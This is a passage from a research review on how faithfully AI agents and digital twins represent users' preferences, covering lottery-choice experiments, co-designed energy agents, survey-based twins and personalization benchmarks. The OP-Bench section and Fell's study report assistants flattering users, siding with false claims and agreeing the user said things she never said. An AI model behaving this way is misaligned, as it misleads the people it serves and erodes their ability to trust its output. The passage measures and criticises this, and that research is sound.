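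Influences that people don't notice also leave traces, but these traces can mislead an agent. An agent with enough data on the stocking shoppers would learn to buy whatever was on the right. This would match their behaviour, but none of them would want it. A preference that a person hasn't yet formed leaves no trace, and neither does a wish she has never acted on, such as the traveller's wish for the noon flight.

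### An experiment with written prompts and observed choices

Economists distinguish between people's *stated preferences*, which are what they say they want, and their *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices imply they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which is more useful to an AI agent, analysing results from 267 American adults recruited online.

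Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with statistics such as the average payment and the chance of the top prize on screen. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the prompt and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

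Ellis and Huang made two agents for each subject, both using Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the subject's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the prompt. Each agent then predicted the subject's 13 new choices. The subject's bonus payment could come from a lottery that an agent had picked for them.

| What the agent had | New choices matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% | 8.5 |
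| The subject's prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| The 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The difference between showing and telling is statistically clear but small, at less than half a choice in 13. The agent with no personal information already matched 65% of choices, so showing an agent all 13 choices added only about one correct prediction. Telling it what the person wanted, in a prompt averaging 239 characters, achieved two thirds of that gain.

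As few as two observed choices between lotteries worked as well as the average prompt when the choices were hard ones, where reasonable people differ. Two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, brought the agent to only 68%. Further choices of either type helped by smaller and smaller amounts, as the statistical theory predicts.

#### Why the prompts were less informative

To test whether words were the problem, Ellis and Huang had Claude look at each subject's 13 choices and write a prompt under the same instructions the subjects had. Claude's prompts were more than six times as long as the subjects' and used the words "expected" and "value" much more often, while the subjects tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. A new agent given Claude's prompts matched 73% of choices, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent that saw the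 choices.

So in this setting the preferences could be put into words, and weren't tacit in Polanyi's strong sense. The subjects' difficulty was mostly in finding the words. But Claude wrote its prompts from the subjects' choices, so the test doesn't show that the subjects were aware of all these preferences. The result also depends on which model writes the prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the subjects' own, although its match rate reached 74% with Claude's prompts. Ellis and Huang also report that the two agents' match rates were closer when a subject's prompt resembled Claude's, but this resemblance explains only about 1% of the variation.

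#### Who gained from showing

The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent that saw the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The prompt's disadvantage relative to choices was smaller for subjects who were more comfortable with AI tools or more patient. This may reflect what some researchers call machine fluency, the skill of instructing AI systems.

The clearest difference involved a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people choose a guaranteed sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, but choose a 20% chance of the larger sum over a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, someone who chooses the smaller sum in the first pair should not switch to the larger sum in the second.

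Ellis and Huang counted how many such departures from the theory each subject showed, from none to four. Among subjects with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each departure lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more departures have preferences with more parts to describe, and that choices reflect all the parts without the person having to list them.

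An agent can therefore represent one person less faithfully than another even if it has the same amount of data on both. In this experiment, agents were less faithful to people with more complicated preferences, whether those people told the agent what they wanted or showed it, and the gap was larger when they could only tell it. A record of past choices therefore improves an agent's faithfulness more for these people than for others.

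### How far a few choices can go

The finding that two choices can replace a written prompt is encouraging for people with little data, but it comes from choices between lotteries, which are unusually simple. A standard economic model that describes people mainly by one number, their aversion to risk, matched 75% of the new choices, about as many as Claude did. If an agent has roughly one number to learn, it can learn much of what it needs from a couple of good signals. Even choosing a plane ticket involves price, travel time, departure time and the number of stops, and an agent may need separate signals to learn how a person trades each of these against the others.

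The new lotteries were also close variants of the old ones, whereas a user's next task for her agent is often unlike her last. The experiment does not show that an agent could use her lottery choices to predict which insurance she would buy, let alone how she would want it to answer her landlord.

Ellis and Huang selected the lotteries to be informative, but everyday records can consist mostly of easy choices, such as bookings where the cheapest flight was also the quickest. This is a reason for agents to ask well-chosen questions, or to offer a new user a few hard choices at the start.

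Some details of the design probably favoured the prompts. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose prompts contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into them. The subjects also had their own past choices in front of them, which few people do when they write instructions for an assistant. But they wrote only once and never saw how an agent interpreted their prompts. A person who could correct the agent after a bad prediction would probably do better.

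The experiment also measures fidelity only by whether the agent predicts the next choice. A subject who learned that her two choices contradicted each other might want to change one or stand by both. In either case, the agent that saw her choices would get credit for reproducing the contradiction. Since the way people are asked about gambles affects which ones they prefer, an agent that had learned from the prices people put on the lotteries might have inferred different preferences for the same subjects.

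Ellis and Huang point out that what people say and what they choose could differ more in other settings, for example when people are impatient or want to make a good impression. The traveller who keeps booking the 6 a.m. flight and regretting it might write "no early flights". That instruction would conflict with her bookings, but it would be better evidence than they are of what she would endorse.

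When a user's prompt and choices conflict, which one the agent follows may depend on the company that made it. Ellis and Huang also tested agents that had both. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The two models could therefore act quite differently for a user with a long record and a short instruction, and the user probably wouldn't know why.

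### Agents that people helped to write

Another way to find out what someone wants is to write a description of them and let them correct it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, used this method with 12 people in the UK to study decisions about home energy. Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality and household. Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5, turned the answers into a description, which the participant revised in an interview of about an hour. Participants then answered three questions about energy policy or services and saw how an agent using their description answered them. If the agent was clearly wrong, it tried again with an updated description.

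Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Fell then gave the participants and their agents a new set of scenarios to answer separately. Agreement between participants and their agents ranged from complete to almost none.

Participants sometimes supported neither side of a question, but their agents never did, and the agents expressed strong views more often. The agents also resembled each other much more than the participants did. For example, all the agents supported cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households, but some participants did not. The agents did best on questions where participants mostly agreed, which is where the personal description mattered least. These results are what one would expect if the agents still relied heavily on the model's prior after a survey and an hour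 of conversation.

Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds. One man had opposed automated control of his appliances. After reading his agent's response, he realised he objected only to control by outsiders and would be happy to use smart controls himself. Another participant thought discounted tariffs should encourage people to use electricity at certain times, so that they wouldn't just sit and watch television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their routines. The participant came to agree and said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although its answer contradicted what they had just said.

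It is hard to say whether an agent like this is faithful. If people endorse its view after considering something they had missed, it may serve them better than a copy of their first answer would. The man with the smart controls seems to be an example. But people may also agree because an answer is well written, or because it makes them look kind. Fell thinks several such effects work together in what he calls an "overtrust engine". Participants saw only a few tests, most of which ended well because the agent could try again. They may have wanted something they had helped to build to succeed. People also tend to accept vague, flattering statements as descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect.

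A study could separate these explanations by showing people an equally fluent answer that argues for the opposite view and telling them that it also came from their agent. If they accepted it just as readily, their endorsement would be poor evidence that the agent represents them. Fell did not run such a test, and his study is small, with one model and an unfamiliar subject on which many people have no firm views. He notes that people's answers to such questions can change within a short time, so some of the disagreement in the later survey may come from participants changing their answers. That would not explain why the agents' errors so often went in the same direction. On a proposal to slow electric car charging when little renewable power is available, every agent that took the opposite side from its principal supported the proposal.

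### Whether users can notice in time

If people could tell in advance that an agent would represent them badly, they could correct it or keep it away from important decisions. Ellis and Huang tested this by letting subjects choose which of their two agents to use. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the one that turned out to be more accurate, not significantly better than chance. Most subjects chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate.

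This test was partly unfair because, with only 13 new choices, luck often decides which of two similar agents does better. If one agent is three percentage points more accurate and the two disagree on a quarter of choices, as they did in this experiment, a person would have to check around 2,000 choices to be reasonably sure which is better. Still, a subject with no self-knowledge could have been right 62% of the time by always picking the agent that saw their choices, and the subjects' own judgments of which agent knew them better were no more accurate than that.

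People are better at spotting a wrong answer to a specific question. One of Fell's participants, who was evenly split on a proposal, complained that the agent's answer left out this reluctance. Others toned down flattering descriptions, such as one that called a participant environmentally responsible. An agent that asks for approval before each purchase or message makes use of this ability. But many of Fell's participants wanted an agent because they found energy tariffs confusing or tedious, and people who hand over a task for that reason are unlikely to check the agent's work carefully.

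Correcting one answer doesn't necessarily fix the next. Fell's agents kept supporting discounted tariffs for one participant until their description of the person explicitly stated a preference for other kinds of help. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral. The agent had drawn a firmer conclusion from the correction than the evidence supported. Someone who had seen it answer the first question correctly would have had no reason to expect this error, which is known as *over-extrapolation*.

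A fairer check would have people answer several new questions before seeing what their agent would have done. A dozen questions are too few to tell two good agents apart, but they would usually reveal one that is wrong half the time. Fell suggests going further and limiting agents to the kinds of decision on which they have already agreed well with the person.

An agent that justifies a choice only with general principles, and mentions nothing particular about the person's life, may be relying on its prior. In Fell's study, nobody had discussed electric cars in the interviews, and agreement between agents and participants was among the lowest when the later survey asked about charging them. The participants worried about needing the car in an emergency, while their agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid. Where the agents lacked specific information, they tended to appeal to "core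 values".

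## Studies that predict a person's answers from more or less information

Fell's study was small, and Ellis and Huang's covered only lotteries. Researchers use *digital twins* to find out how fidelity changes as a record grows from a few facts to hundreds. A digital twin is a language model that is given information about one real person and instructed to answer questions as that person would. Researchers can vary how much of the person's record they give the model.

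In three large studies, using a rich record of a person instead of basic demographic facts improved predictions by anywhere from almost nothing to 12 percentage points. The best explanation is that a record helps when it covers the same subjects as the questions.

### Building and scoring a twin

Researchers usually build a twin without training a model. They put the person's information into a model's prompt, tell the model to answer as that person would, and ask a question whose answer they left out of that information. They can score the model's answer in several ways.

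*Accuracy* is how close the twin's answer is to the person's. For a yes-or-no question, the two either match or they don't. For a rating scale, some researchers give partial credit by dividing the error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

*Correlation across people* measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers to a question also gave high answers. It can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give an example with two people of similar demographics who rate how much they feel a lack of control:

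| | First person | Second person | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer | 2 | 4 | |
| Twin with demographics only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twin with the full record | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both kinds of twin are off by one point, so they are equally accurate. But the twins with demographics give the same answer for both people, while the twins with full records rank them correctly, which raises the correlation from 0 to 1. Similarly, in the real data for this question, full records raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

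A company deciding whom to offer an airport lounge pass mainly needs to rank travellers correctly, but an agent buying tickets needs to know how much each traveller would pay to avoid a wait. If the agent's estimates for an hour's wait are all $10 too high, it will buy some travellers the wrong ticket even if it ranks them perfectly. The ranking is still useful, because a developer who discovers the error can subtract $10 from every estimate.

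*Spread* is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the people's answers. A spread below 1 means the twins' answers vary less than the people's. This is a fault in a simulated survey, which should show how much people disagree, but in an agent it may come from moving guesses toward the average to reduce error. If the best available guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error have a spread of only 0.2.

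*Normalized accuracy* is a twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, which adjusts for people not always repeating their own answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and repeated 79.5% of their answers.

These scores can sound better than they are. In the same survey, a program that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of about 75% without any personal information. Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100%. If someone answers yes to a question 70% of the time and no otherwise, two of her answers will match only 58% of the time, but a twin that always says yes will be right 70% of the time.

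### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults in 2024. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life story, work, health, money and politics, using a script that other researchers had written for a different project. Each participant spoke an average of about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

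The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had also covered, which left 150. The twins with demographics had only a person's age, race, gender, ideology and party. The twins with survey data had the person's other survey answers and the personality test.

An earlier version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reported normalized accuracy of 83% from interviews, 82% from surveys, 86% from both and 74% from demographics alone. The latest revision compares OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), and reports a slightly lower 71% for GPT-4o from demographics alone.

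| Information the twin had | Accuracy with GPT-4o (normalized) | Accuracy with Claude Opus 5.5 (normalized) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% (71%) | 60.4% (77%) |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 56.2% (71%) | 59.7% (76%) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (82%) | 69.3% (88%) |
| Two-hour interview | 65.6% (83%) | 69.4% (88%) |
| Interview and survey | 68.3% (86%) | 72.8% (92%) |

Twins of every kind were about four points more accurate with Opus 5.5 than with the older GPT-4o, so the newer model didn't reduce the advantage of having more data. Twins with both sources beat twins with demographics by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and by 12.4 points with Opus 5.5. Even with Opus 5.5, twins with demographics were only one point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Twins with both sources got two thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency.

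Training a model on other people's answers didn't make up for a lack of information about the person. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. For twins given interviews and surveys, training raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Opus 5.5's. It did little for twins given only demographics, which reached 62.2%.

#### How much of the interview mattered

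The paragraph that people wrote about themselves didn't help predict their answers. The researchers asked them to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, and one 20-year-old New Yorker wrote about family, sports and trying new restaurants. It's hard to infer the person's views on government spending or religion from that. The short prompts in Ellis and Huang's experiment were much more useful, probably because people wrote them for the task. A new user will probably help an agent more by answering a question about the task than by introducing herself.

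A fairly short record can be enough if it covers the right subjects. Removing a random 80% of each interview, which left the equivalent of 24 minutes, lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of the gain over predictions from demographics. But a random fifth includes something from most topics, so it is probably more informative than the first 24 minutes of a conversation.

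To see what the interviews contributed, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 look for each survey answer in the transcripts of 200 participants. On average, participants stated the answers to about 10% of the questions in their interviews, and stated or implied the answers to 41%. For example, one participant said they had been "on disability for about 17 years", which implies that they have no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered about 70% of the questions on facts and behaviour but only about a quarter of those on political and social attitudes. Twins with interviews did better than twins with survey answers on background and work, but worse on attitudes.

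#### Choices with money at stake

The games are closer to what an agent does because participants made choices that could affect their pay. In one, they divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they decided how much money to send to someone who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it.

More data did not reduce the average prediction error here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with both interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Twins given more data were slightly better at telling people apart within each game, with an average correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.04, but people's own choices had a correlation of 0.44 across the two sessions.

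The twins played much as the model did when it had no information about a person. In the second game, Opus 5.5 sent 50% of the money without any such information, and every kind of twin sent between 51% and 59% on average. The real participants sent 68%. Opus 5.5 found no direct statement of how the person would play in any of the transcripts it examined, and it found grounds for an inference in only about 5% of cases.

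A two-hour life story may therefore not help an agent much when it has to spend someone's money. Ellis and Huang's agents, by contrast, learned something from just 13 lottery choices. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to what people say about themselves.

### New questions for people with 500 answers on record

Peng and colleagues gave their twins a harder test. Their panel of about 2,000 Americans had each spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and responses to classic psychology experiments. The researchers then invited the panel to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 people did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

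The twins, which used GPT-4.1, answered the same new questions:

| Information the twin had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. It helped the twins tell people apart, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers remained weak. Part of that correlation arose because some participants saw different versions of a question, so it was above zero even when the model knew nothing about them.

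The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins' answers shrink too much toward the base model's. Twins with full records also gave answers closer to those of twins with no information than to those of the people they represented. But with a correlation of 0.2, even ideal guesses would vary little and stay much closer to the average than most people's answers do, so these results alone can't show that the twins' answers shrank too much.

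There is clearer evidence that the prior itself was biased. The twins' mean answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Some of the errors formed a pattern. For example, the twins trusted other people more, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive than their human counterparts did. If an agent that manages privacy settings had this last bias, it would tend to share more data than its principals want, and a long record would not necessarily correct the bias.

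The record probably also lacked some relevant information. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on other participants' answers to each question. Even with full records and 650 people in its training data, the program's correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, although the twins had seen nobody's answers to the new questions. So a better method could have got somewhat more out of the 500 answers, but probably not much more.

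### Unequal accuracy with the same questionnaire

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The amount of data can't explain these differences, because everyone in the panel had answered the same questionnaire.

One possible reason is that the model's training text contains more from or about educated people, so its prior fits them better. Another is that some groups give less consistent answers, which are harder to predict however good the agent is. Park and colleagues can separate these explanations to some extent because they surveyed people twice. With Opus 5.5, the gaps between the groups with the most and the least accurate twins were as follows, in percentage points:

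| Groups compared by | Twins with demographics | Twins with interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Participants who hadn't finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000 had the least accurate twins, and they also changed their own answers the most between the two surveys. For income, differences in how consistently people answered could account for the whole gap in accuracy. But for education, the accuracy gap among twins given demographics was about twice the gap in consistency, so a prior that fits educated people better probably also contributed. This estimate is rough because only about 24 participants hadn't finished high school.

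Rich records reduced the education gap from 6.9 points to 2.7. This fits the statistical theory, in which a person's own data help most when the prior is wrong. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the record contained little information about the new questions, so the twins' answers still depended on the prior. That may be why the differences between groups persisted despite 500 answers per person.

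As in Ellis and Huang's experiment, people with equal amounts of data were not represented equally faithfully. Less educated people would be at a further disadvantage if they also had shorter records.

Some gaps widened with more data. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The gap by race grew from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with interviews, which was about the same as the racial gap in people's own consistency.

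### Adding a record a quarter at a time

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, measured how fidelity changed as they added data. They used 949 questions from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. The twins of the 500 people they studied all had 38 demographic facts. The researchers kept back 183 questions for testing and added the answers to the other 728 in four equal parts, starting with the questions on which people's answers varied most. A random order worked equally well.

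They tested three small open models, each with two prompt formats and with or without reasoning before the answer. Averaged over these 12 combinations, the results were:

| Information the twin had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic facts | 0.687 | 0.29 |
| And 182 answers | 0.686 | 0.33 |
| And 364 answers | 0.712 | 0.42 |
| And 546 answers | 0.728 | 0.50 |
| And 728 answers | 0.739 | 0.51 |

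The full record raised accuracy by 5.2 points and the correlation by 0.22. The first quarter of the answers added nothing to average accuracy, and the last quarter added almost nothing to the correlation. Most of the improvement came from the middle two quarters.

Statistical theory predicts that the first answers should help most, so their small effect needs an explanation. The twins already had 38 facts about people's work, education and families, which may have provided the easiest gains. The test questions also covered ten areas of life, from health to housing, so any one answer was relevant to only a few of them. Extra text also sometimes seems to have made predictions worse. In its best set-up, the score of Google's Gemma 4 fell from 0.748 to 0.705 with the first 182 answers, and rose above 0.748 only with 364.

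Personal data also helped more on harder questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the test questions into three groups by how often one model, Qwen 3, got them right with no information about the person. Going from demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the easiest third and 8.6 points on the hardest. Having little data on a user therefore lowers accuracy only slightly on questions where most people give the answer the model would have guessed anyway.

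#### How the prompt presents the record

One prompt format gave the model every question with the person's exact answer, and the other gave it a prose summary. With the full record, exact answers led to higher accuracy than summaries for all three models. The gain was largest for Ministral 3 without reasoning, which scored 0.657 with summaries and 0.755 with exact answers. Adding all 728 answers to its summaries improved its accuracy by only 0.044.

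The summaries left out how strongly people answered. When asked whether she gets annoyed at people who take her attention away, one woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. Her summary mentioned only that she doesn't react with annoyance, so the twin had no information about how strong her denial was. An assistant that condenses years of conversation into a short profile could lose the same kind of detail, mainly for users with long histories.

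Summaries don't always reduce accuracy this much. Peng and colleagues cut their records to about a tenth of the length but kept the exact personality test scores, and the twins did about as well as before. When Park and colleagues turned the interviews into lists of facts, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The effect seems to depend on whether the summary keeps the details needed to answer the next question.

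Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation for two of the three models but made little difference to accuracy. It also took 3 to 21 times as long.

### Why the gains differ so much

Twins given the full record were more accurate than twins given only demographics, by 0.2 points in Peng and colleagues' studies, 5.2 points in Kinzinger and Hartmann's and 12.4 points in Park and colleagues' survey with Opus 5.5. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Park and colleagues count only exact matches for the survey, while the other two studies give partial credit on rating scales. If a twin's answer on a seven-point scale moves from one step away to exact, its score for that question rises from 0 to 1 when only exact matches count, but from 5/6 to 1 with partial credit.

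Correlations also mean different things depending on whether they are computed within each person or across people. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for personality in twins with interviews, but this compares the five trait scores within each person. If most people are more agreeable than neurotic, a twin that reproduces only this pattern will already get a fairly high score. When the researchers compared the same twins across people, one trait at a time, the correlation was 0.56. The difference was even larger for the games. Twins with demographics had a correlation of 0.56 within people, because the model could predict in which games people tend to give more, but only 0.04 across people. The comparison across people is a better measure of personalization, because an agent has to capture how its principal differs from others.

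Different scoring can't fully explain the difference in results, since Kinzinger and Hartmann used nearly the same measures as Peng and colleagues and found much larger gains. They think the German panel contains more information about what makes each person different. This is plausible, but their test questions were also much more similar to the questions in the twins' records. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the test questions at random from the same survey, so many answers on the same topics stayed in the records. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' survey, when a twin had to predict a person's view of premarital sex, its record included that person's view of sex between young teenagers. Peng and colleagues' twins had to use results from personality and cognitive tests to predict decisions about news articles and jobs.

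The games provide the best evidence for this explanation because they involve the same people, records and model as the survey. The records improved predictions by up to 12 points for survey questions closely related to their contents, but did not improve predictions for the games. A personal agent's records could also be closely or only distantly related to its task. Someone's last 20 grocery orders are closely related to her next one, but her emails may be of little use for predicting how she would split a bill with a stranger.

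Newer models don't seem to remove the difference. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 on its best setting, which had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.23.

Opus 5.5 made fuller use of rich records in Park and colleagues' rerun. Twins given demographics agreed with an uninformed version of the model on 75% of survey questions and with the real person on 61%. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the uninformed model on 64% and with the person on 73%. This reverses the pattern that Peng and colleagues found, but the rerun used Park and colleagues' own participants and survey, where the records were closely related to the questions. Finding out how much of the reversal is due to the model would require giving Opus 5.5 the 500 answers from Peng and colleagues' study and having it predict the 164 outcomes.

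## Tests of assistants given long and short user histories

A personal agent has to write replies and pick products, often from a vague request, while a digital twin only has to answer a questionnaire. The agent can also bring up personal information at the wrong moment. Researchers use personalization benchmarks to test assistants on such tasks. The results suggest that a few relevant facts about a person provide much of the benefit of a long record, and that personal information makes some answers worse. They are much less informative about people whose records really are short, because researchers mostly leave those people out.

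### How a personalization benchmark works

A benchmark gives an assistant a user's history, such as past purchases or chats, and a new request, then measures how well the response fits the user. To find out whether the history matters, researchers repeat the same requests with all, part or none of it, which is called an ablation. They can also swap in a stranger's history. If the score rises just as much as with the user's own history, the assistant is benefiting from the extra text and not from knowing the user.

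Benchmarks measure how well an assistant's answers fit the user in several ways. If the user has written her own version of a text, such as a headline, a program can count how many words the assistant's version shares with hers. Open questions have no reference answer, so a second language model usually grades the response. Some benchmarks simulate the user's tastes with reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer. Others check whether the assistant picks the product that the user actually bought.

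### Quick gains from the first few items

In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of items from a user's history on LaMP-QA, a benchmark with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. A language model grades whether each answer covers the aspects of the question that matter to that user. With two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, scores rose quickly with the first few items and then levelled off, dipping slightly at some longer history lengths. Su and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or conflicting preferences cause the dips.

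They also compared four models with no history and with ten items:

| Model | No history | Ten items |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.492 | 0.650 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.376 | 0.445 |

The two larger models gained more from the same number of history items. The gains also depended on the task. When Qwen3-8B wrote headlines, paper titles and tweets in the user's style, three history items raised its word-overlap score only from 0.315 to 0.325.

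Some of the benefit came from telling the model what to look for. Su and colleagues wrote a list of 13 ways an answer can suit a person, such as fitting her budget or giving no more detail than she can handle. Adding this list, which is the same for every user, raised DeepSeek's score from 0.650 to 0.742. When the model wrote its own list for each user and question, the score fell to 0.594.

New users may not see the same quick early gains. The system searched each user's history for the items most relevant to the question, so the first few it retrieved were probably the most useful in a longer record. A new user's first few remarks may be unrelated to her next question.

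### Choosing among products that a shopper considered

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real shopping records in *APeB* and found much smaller gains for language models. Their 5,648 cases come from a short-video and livestream platform where people can buy products. Each shopper searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within half an hour. The model is given a search query and the products the shopper viewed, 14 on average, and has to pick the one the shopper bought. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

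Every case has a vague version that uses an early query, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and a clear version that uses a later one, such as "oversized long-sleeve". Yang and colleagues ran each version twice, once with no history and once with 60 records from the shopper's previous two months. They compared language models with UniSAR, a conventional recommender that they trained on past searches and purchases.

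| Model | Vague query, no history | Vague query, 60 records | Clear query, no history | Clear query, 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSAR (trained recommender) | 14.1% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 22.7% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 31.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

With a vague query, the records raised the recommender's accuracy by 11.8 points but GPT-5.2's by only 1.8. The two were about equally accurate once they had the records. The recommender gained more because it predicted poorly from the query alone, while GPT-5.2 could already make good guesses about what someone who types "campus ootd" might buy. For vague queries, replacing this recommender with a language model would therefore help new users a great deal but make little difference to long-time users.

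A clearer query helped much more than a user history did. GPT-5.2 was right 33.4% of the time on clear queries with no history, compared with 25.6% on vague queries with 60 records. A new user who can say what she wants may therefore get a better pick than a long-time user whose query is vague. But these shoppers wrote their clear queries after looking at products, and a new user might not be able to write one at the start. Records also helped more when the query was clear, adding four points to GPT-5.2's accuracy. The first six records provided nearly half of that gain.

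In a sample of 500 vague cases, both models that Yang and colleagues tested were slightly less accurate with 240 records than with 60. Newer models did not do much better, with GPT-5.5 reaching 25.4% accuracy on vague queries with 60 records.

The records do contain useful evidence. When GPT-5.2 compared the purchased product with one alternative at a time, the shopper's own history raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%, while a stranger's history lowered it to 68%. On 100 vague cases, human judges picked the right product 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 25%. The model seems to have missed some of the evidence in the records, but even people were usually wrong. Purchases also depend on what is in stock and what the platform shows the shopper.

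These difficulties would not have shown up in an easier test. When Yang and colleagues used random products as the alternatives, instead of products the shopper had viewed, GPT-5.2 was right on 95.9% of vague queries. It could rule out most of the random products without knowing anything about the shopper.

### Personal information where it does not belong

A record also gives an assistant things to bring up when it shouldn't. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 questions designed to provoke three kinds of over-personalization:

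- **Irrelevance** is putting personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. An algorithm engineer who asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew probably doesn't want an answer about software.
- **Sycophancy** is siding with the user against the facts or against good judgment. In one question, an engineer at an electric car company assumes that electric cars produce no emissions under any circumstances. This category also includes agreeing that the user once said something she never said.
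- **Repetition** is giving much the same answer to different questions.

Hu and colleagues tested six language models without memory and with four memory systems. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 100 means no over-personalization:

| Type of question | No memory | Simple search of past conversations | MemU, a more elaborate memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the user's interests | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
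| Seemingly related to them | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| False factual claims | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Extreme value claims | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| False claims about past conversations | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

Across all the models, memory lowered the average score by 26% to 61%, partly because the memory systems fetched stored facts even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave these facts more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. Instructions to filter or condense the memories helped somewhat, but the methods that reduced over-personalization most also tended to make the assistant worse at recalling facts it needed.

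These scores don't measure how often memory does harm in everyday use, because human reviewers kept only questions for which the answer written with memory was less appropriate than the one written without it. The repetition score also counts any similarity between answers as a fault, even though a vegetarian who asks for several recipes should get meatless ones each time.

Hu and colleagues did not vary the length of the record, and users with a lot of data may not be the worst affected. The memory systems could fetch up to five items per question. A record with thousands of items might contain five relevant ones, but an assistant with only six facts about someone could fetch nearly all of them every time, relevant or not.

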